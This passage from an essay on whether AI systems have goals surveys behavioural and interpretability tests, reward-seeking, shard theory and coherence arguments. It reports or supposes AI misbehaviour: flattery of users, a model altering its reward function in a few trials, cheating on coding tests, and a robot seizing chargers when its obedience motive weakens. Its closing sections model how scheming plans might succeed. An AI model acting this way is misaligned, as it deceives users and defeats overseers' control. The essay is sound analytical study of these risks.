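These questions mostly gave the model an aim, so its answers revealed what it believed. A test of what the model wants would have to infer the aim from the answers. Researchers could take many conversations, estimate how much each of two possible answers would please the user, and check whether the difference predicted the model's choice. Since training also rewarded correctness and brevity, they would add a score for each and see whether the predictions improved. If they did, "wants to please" would be only part of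 the best description. The researchers would also need to know the model's beliefs, because a model that praises a bad poem may be trying to please the user or may think the poem is good.

### A goal as an internal state

Two systems can behave alike for different reasons and later behave differently. The delivery robot with a hand-written table goes to the right door until the post room moves, and anyone who had looked inside the robot could have predicted that failure. This is the main argument for identifying a goal with an internal state that represents an outcome and functions as a desire.

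Part of a goal's role is to motivate behaviour. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models did not perform better when working for outcomes they had ranked highly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that models' choices between pairs of outcomes are not evidence of values that motivate behaviour.

To support the claim that a model has the goal of pleasing users, researchers would look for activity inside the model that tracks how pleased the user is likely to be with an answer. This activity should change when only the user's tastes change. Artificially raising it for one answer should also make the model more likely to give that answer, whether the subject is poetry or tax.

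*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a search of the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B for states that represent how much the model wants to do a task. Beckmann and Butlin also describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activity that was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the direction became strong for phishing. It seems to represent what the current character prefers, so finding it would not tell us what the model prefers in every role.

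Training a model on rewards for approval, correctness and brevity could produce a separate internal state for users' approval, or a single state for the overall quality of an answer that all three influence. It could also produce only habits, such as agreeing when the user sounds confident. Saying that the model wants to please users fits only the first case well. Behavioural tests alone might take a long time to distinguish these cases. But internal evidence depends on behaviour too, as the title of *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* suggests. Researchers can't label an internal pattern "expected approval" without checking what the model does when the pattern changes.

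### A goal as the result of a learning history

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does. This builds on a common view that an organ's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Having a function is not enough to have a goal, though, since a heart has a function but is not an agent.

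Butlin proposes that a system has a goal only if it learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to over a series of interactions. By this standard, AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, has a function but not a goal. Each training step compared its label with the correct one, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next. A network that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning does have a goal, because its moves change what appears on the screen and it learns from their later effects. It may need to make a move that earns nothing now so that it can score later, and its learning rule passes credit for the score back to that move.

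This account is appealing because the system's history sets the standard of success, not an observer, so the evidence for our claim would be in the training records. In pretraining, as in AlexNet's training, the model's predictions don't affect what it sees next, so Butlin denies that a model with only pretraining is an agent. By the same reasoning, the stages of Olmo 3's training that used prewritten answers could not give it a goal, but its reinforcement learning might. A model trained on three rewards would have their combination as its goal, with pleasing users as one part.

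Whether we can say a system has a goal also depends on what we count as one action. Butlin excludes systems that repeatedly choose among slot machines, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. A language model trained on ratings is in a similar position if each complete answer is one action that ends the episode. But if each word is an action, the opening words change what the model sees next, and training can reinforce them for leading to an ending that raters liked. Rating whole conversations would strengthen the case that the model has a goal, since it could then learn to say things now that please the user later.

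Suppose developers use supervised learning to train a second model to copy the first exactly. Butlin accepts that, on this account, the copy is not an agent, even though it flatters the same users in the same words. Whether the copy is an agent hardly matters to a developer who needs to know what it will do after release.

An agent's training history is also a poor guide to how it will behave in new conditions. Training rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching coins, yet it ran past them when they were moved. Butlin's account gives the standard by which that agent failed. It is not meant to describe what someone has in mind when acting, or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

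### Can tests of goals be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard object to both behavioural and internal tests. One objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. Our model might want this user to be pleased, or want a high rating, or want to avoid complaints. An experimenter can tell many of these goals apart by creating situations where they conflict, such as one where a delighted user always gives low ratings. If two descriptions never lead to different behaviour in any situation we care about, we have little reason to choose between them.

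In their maze with no cheese, nothing the agent does affects the outcome. A good test needs choices that affect the outcome and that the agent is able to make. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures an agent's abilities, then measures how fully it uses them for a given task. This would distinguish a model that doesn't try to please users from one that can't tell what they like.

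Other agents make the problem harder. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to find the best strategies can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Conversations have this structure, because users respond to flattery and may come to expect more of it. Researchers can avoid the calculation by using scripted users, but then they learn only how the model treats scripted users.

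Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal tests on the grounds that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. It did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks only sorted data points and so had no goals on Butlin's account. The classifier also used only weights, while Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels in their maze network by looking at its activity and then changing it.

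They also argue that goals need not lie entirely inside an agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, a model might respond only to words like "thanks" and "perfect", and the link between these words and being pleased would depend on how users usually talk. An experimenter could break these links by offering the mouse a yellow block, or by having a user say "perfect" sarcastically. If the mouse goes for the block, assuming that it wants yellow things will predict its next choice better than assuming that it wants cheese.

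Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. Their position seems to make goal-directedness less subjective than their title suggests, because an observer who chooses which description to test still can't control whether it predicts what the system does next.

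### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not expect a trained agent to want reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) similarly calls the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximizing reward one of the field's dogmas.

Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Credit assignment would strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if that thought had helped cause the meal. Reward therefore "chisels" into the agent patterns of thought that need not be about reward. An AI that gets reward when a person sees it put rubbish in a bin may learn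 to recognize, pick up and throw away rubbish. If it learns to care about anything, it may care about a clean room.

Training selects agents for getting reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like the redness of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Evolution also selected organisms for passing on their genes, but people do not generally aim to do that.

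Turner adds that an agent that already cares about clean rooms has a reason to avoid pressing its own reward button. Pressing it would strengthen the agent's tendency to press it again, and the rooms would stay dirty.

In a later essay, Turner (TurnTrout) withdraws part of the argument. Turner had assumed that agents early in reinforcement learning would know nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about it to strengthen. But language models have read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Since 2022, Turner has come to see reward-seeking as more likely, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern disagrees more broadly, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

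The later essay also separates wanting reward from finding unintended ways to earn it. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has exploited the task, but it may not care about the reward signal. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, researchers trained Claude in ways that might lead it to alter its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence against a strong desire for reward, but a model could also want reward and pursue it without tampering. Turner proposes testing agents by offering them a clear choice between finishing a task and getting more reward instead. An agent that chose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself, would count against the prediction, provided nobody had trained or told it to seek reward.

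Turner holds that rewarding a model for high ratings doesn't automatically make it want high ratings, or even want to please. The reward may strengthen thoroughness in some conversations and flattery in others.

### Shards and messy goals

Quintin Pope and Turner develop this picture in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). A shard is a piece of learned decision-making that becomes active in situations like those where reward shaped it. A child who has enjoyed juice may at first reach for any cup in view, and later make plans to get juice from the next room. The child also has shards for playing or being near a parent, and what the child does depends on which shards are active and how strongly each supports a plan.

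Mini and colleagues' maze network fits this description fairly well, since nearby cheese seemed to activate one tendency while another drew the agent to the corner. But a small network that chooses one move at a time is weak evidence about systems that make long plans. An observer could also explain any odd choice by adding another shard, so researchers can test the theory only if they can identify in advance which situations activate a shard. For example, they might predict that our model flatters users who sound upset but corrects the same users' arithmetic.

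In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers models with mixed motives, which might care partly about their task, partly about reward and partly about something beyond the present task. He also distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the skills that serve it, so someone could replace the goal and leave the skills intact. A messy system acts through interconnected habits, rules of thumb and partial aims, so its goal is much harder to replace.

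The maze network had features of both clean and messy systems. One edit could redirect it, but its cheese-seeking had no single source. The distinction matters because a small change during training could direct all of a clean system's skills at something harmful, but might affect a messy system in only a few kinds of situation.

### Will capable agents become coherent?

The opposing view is that messy motives are temporary. The delivery robot whose modules took a majority vote could keep turning back and never deliver anything. It does worse by every module's standards, so the robot would have a reason to remove the cycle if it could modify its own rules. Its designers would have the same reason, and buyers would prefer a robot without the cycle. A more capable agent is likely to notice more of these losses and have more ways to fix them. AI Impacts makes this argument for a "force" towards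 goal-directed behaviour.

This force can be weak, however, because training removes an inconsistency only if it hurts the agent's performance in situations that come up. If a cycle in the agent's preferences wastes one minute a year, training provides almost no signal against it. One commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* observes that even after a very long period of evolution, people can still be exploited at the edges of their preferences and have no clear preference between some options. Another warns against overstating how well either evolution or reinforcement learning optimizes. Thornley's objection about committees also applies here, since an agent that looks ahead can avoid many losses even if its preferences remain incomplete.

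Rohin Shah's example of a twitching creature raises a different problem, which is that we can't infer what an agent cares about even from perfect coherence. A model could have perfectly consistent preferences about the answer it is writing now and none about what happens afterwards. Pressure to be coherent would then produce a reliable assistant with no plans for the future.

Larger language models were more consistent in some tests but not in others, so these tests do not settle the matter. A fairer test of the argument would penalize inconsistency during training. Researchers could train one group of agents where trading in cycles loses reward and another where it doesn't, then compare both groups in unfamiliar situations. If the first group became consistent only about the trades it had practised, the penalty would be too narrow to produce one overall goal.

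### Which thing has the goal?

When someone says "this model wants to please," "this model" could mean the weights, which serve many users at once. It could also mean the helpful character the weights produce, a single ongoing conversation, or an agent that combines a model with tools, notes and instructions.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls what we are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. It exists in a thread of conversation, and neither the abstract model nor the hardware is a good candidate for it. Beckmann and Butlin explain some of the reasons. The same weights behave very differently in different contexts, one processor may handle several conversations in parallel, and successive replies in one conversation may come from machines in different states.

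The case is harder when a service switches models mid-conversation. Chalmers's thread continues, but Beckmann and Butlin argue that a new mind has taken over. Their argument rests on information that the text doesn't contain. As a model reads and writes, it stores vectors for each token, which link that token to later steps. With 100 earlier tokens, 80 layers and 8 sets of stored vectors per layer, one step in Llama 3 70B can use 64,000 of these links.

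Some of the links carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If another model took over after Claude wrote "His hunger", it would receive those words without the plan and might end the line with "habit". Switching to another machine running the same model is less disruptive because the new machine can reprocess the text and rebuild nearly the same internal state.

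Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the connections between steps are too weak for anything with a mind to last through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks these stored vectors. Some characters recur in many conversations and have identifiable mechanisms, so Beckmann and Butlin also consider views on which the mind belongs to a character, either within one conversation or across all conversations with the same model.

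A model's beliefs, at least, vary between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case was due to which passage it had written. Evidence about the model's beliefs from one conversation helped to predict its answers in another, but usually less well than evidence from the same conversation.

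To test the claim about pleasing users, an experimenter could change one possible source of the tendency at a time. If the model still flatters users when it plays a stern critic, the tendency probably comes from something deeper than its usual character. If the flattery stops when someone deletes an instruction to keep customers happy, the tendency belongs to the agent as its operators set it up. Several sources can contribute at once. The maze agent with the useless key got its target from the prompt, but its tendency to pursue keys probably came from training. Explanations of misbehaviour as role-play have the same ambiguity, and Dung and Thormann (2026) point out that researchers use the term in different and potentially contradictory ways.

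### Do arguments about dangerous AI need a single goal?

The argument that depends most on a single goal is that a powerful agent maximizing the wrong utility function would sacrifice everything the function leaves out. Mixed motives might prevent this. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of energy between its own project, with a weight of 0.9, and people's needs, with a weight of 0.1. It gives people nothing if every unit is worth as much as the last, but 10 units if value grows with the logarithm of the amount. Some concern for people thus helps only if the AI's other aims have diminishing returns, or if people's basic needs count for far more than the last units of energy spent on its project.

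The argument about power-seeking requires less unity among an agent's goals. Its premise is that resources, and not being shut down, are useful for many different aims. Suppose a delivery robot could take control of every charger in its building, and that this would add 4 points to its parcel module's score and 3 to its battery module's. The plan raises the combined score under any positive weights on the two modules, so it doesn't matter whether they form a single utility function.

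A motive to obey the building's staff could stop the robot from taking control of the charging points. If taking control scores −10 on that motive and all three motives have equal weight, the total is −3 and the robot doesn't do it. But if the motive has only half its usual weight in a situation unlike those in training, the total is +2 and the robot takes control. A robot whose motives shift in weight can therefore be more dangerous than one whose weights are fixed, because its restraint may fail in situations where nobody has tested it.

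The argument still requires aims that extend over time. A model whose only aim concerns its current answer gains nothing from power it would use next week. Several partial aims would be enough if at least one concerned later outcomes and had enough influence on the model's behavior when an opportunity to gain power arose.

Scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later, requires more continuity, because the motive must be active both when the model decides to behave well and when it gets its chance. If a harmful motive is active in one conversation in ten, independently each time, sabotage that takes one conversation could happen fairly often. But a plan that needs the motive in five particular conversations would succeed only once in 100,000 attempts. Such a plan would be more likely to succeed if the agent kept notes that revived the motive,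 or if the same cue triggered it in all five conversations. It also matters whether the goal is in the weights or only in one conversation. Thousands of copies could share an aim in the weights and might cooperate without communicating, whereas an aim that arose in a single conversation would not automatically spread to others.

Many other harms don't require an overall goal. A model can cheat on coding tests, give bad medical advice or delete the wrong files because of a narrow habit or a mistake. Such behaviour can also be harder to find in a model that lacks a unified goal. Dubiński and colleagues' models, for example, misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data.
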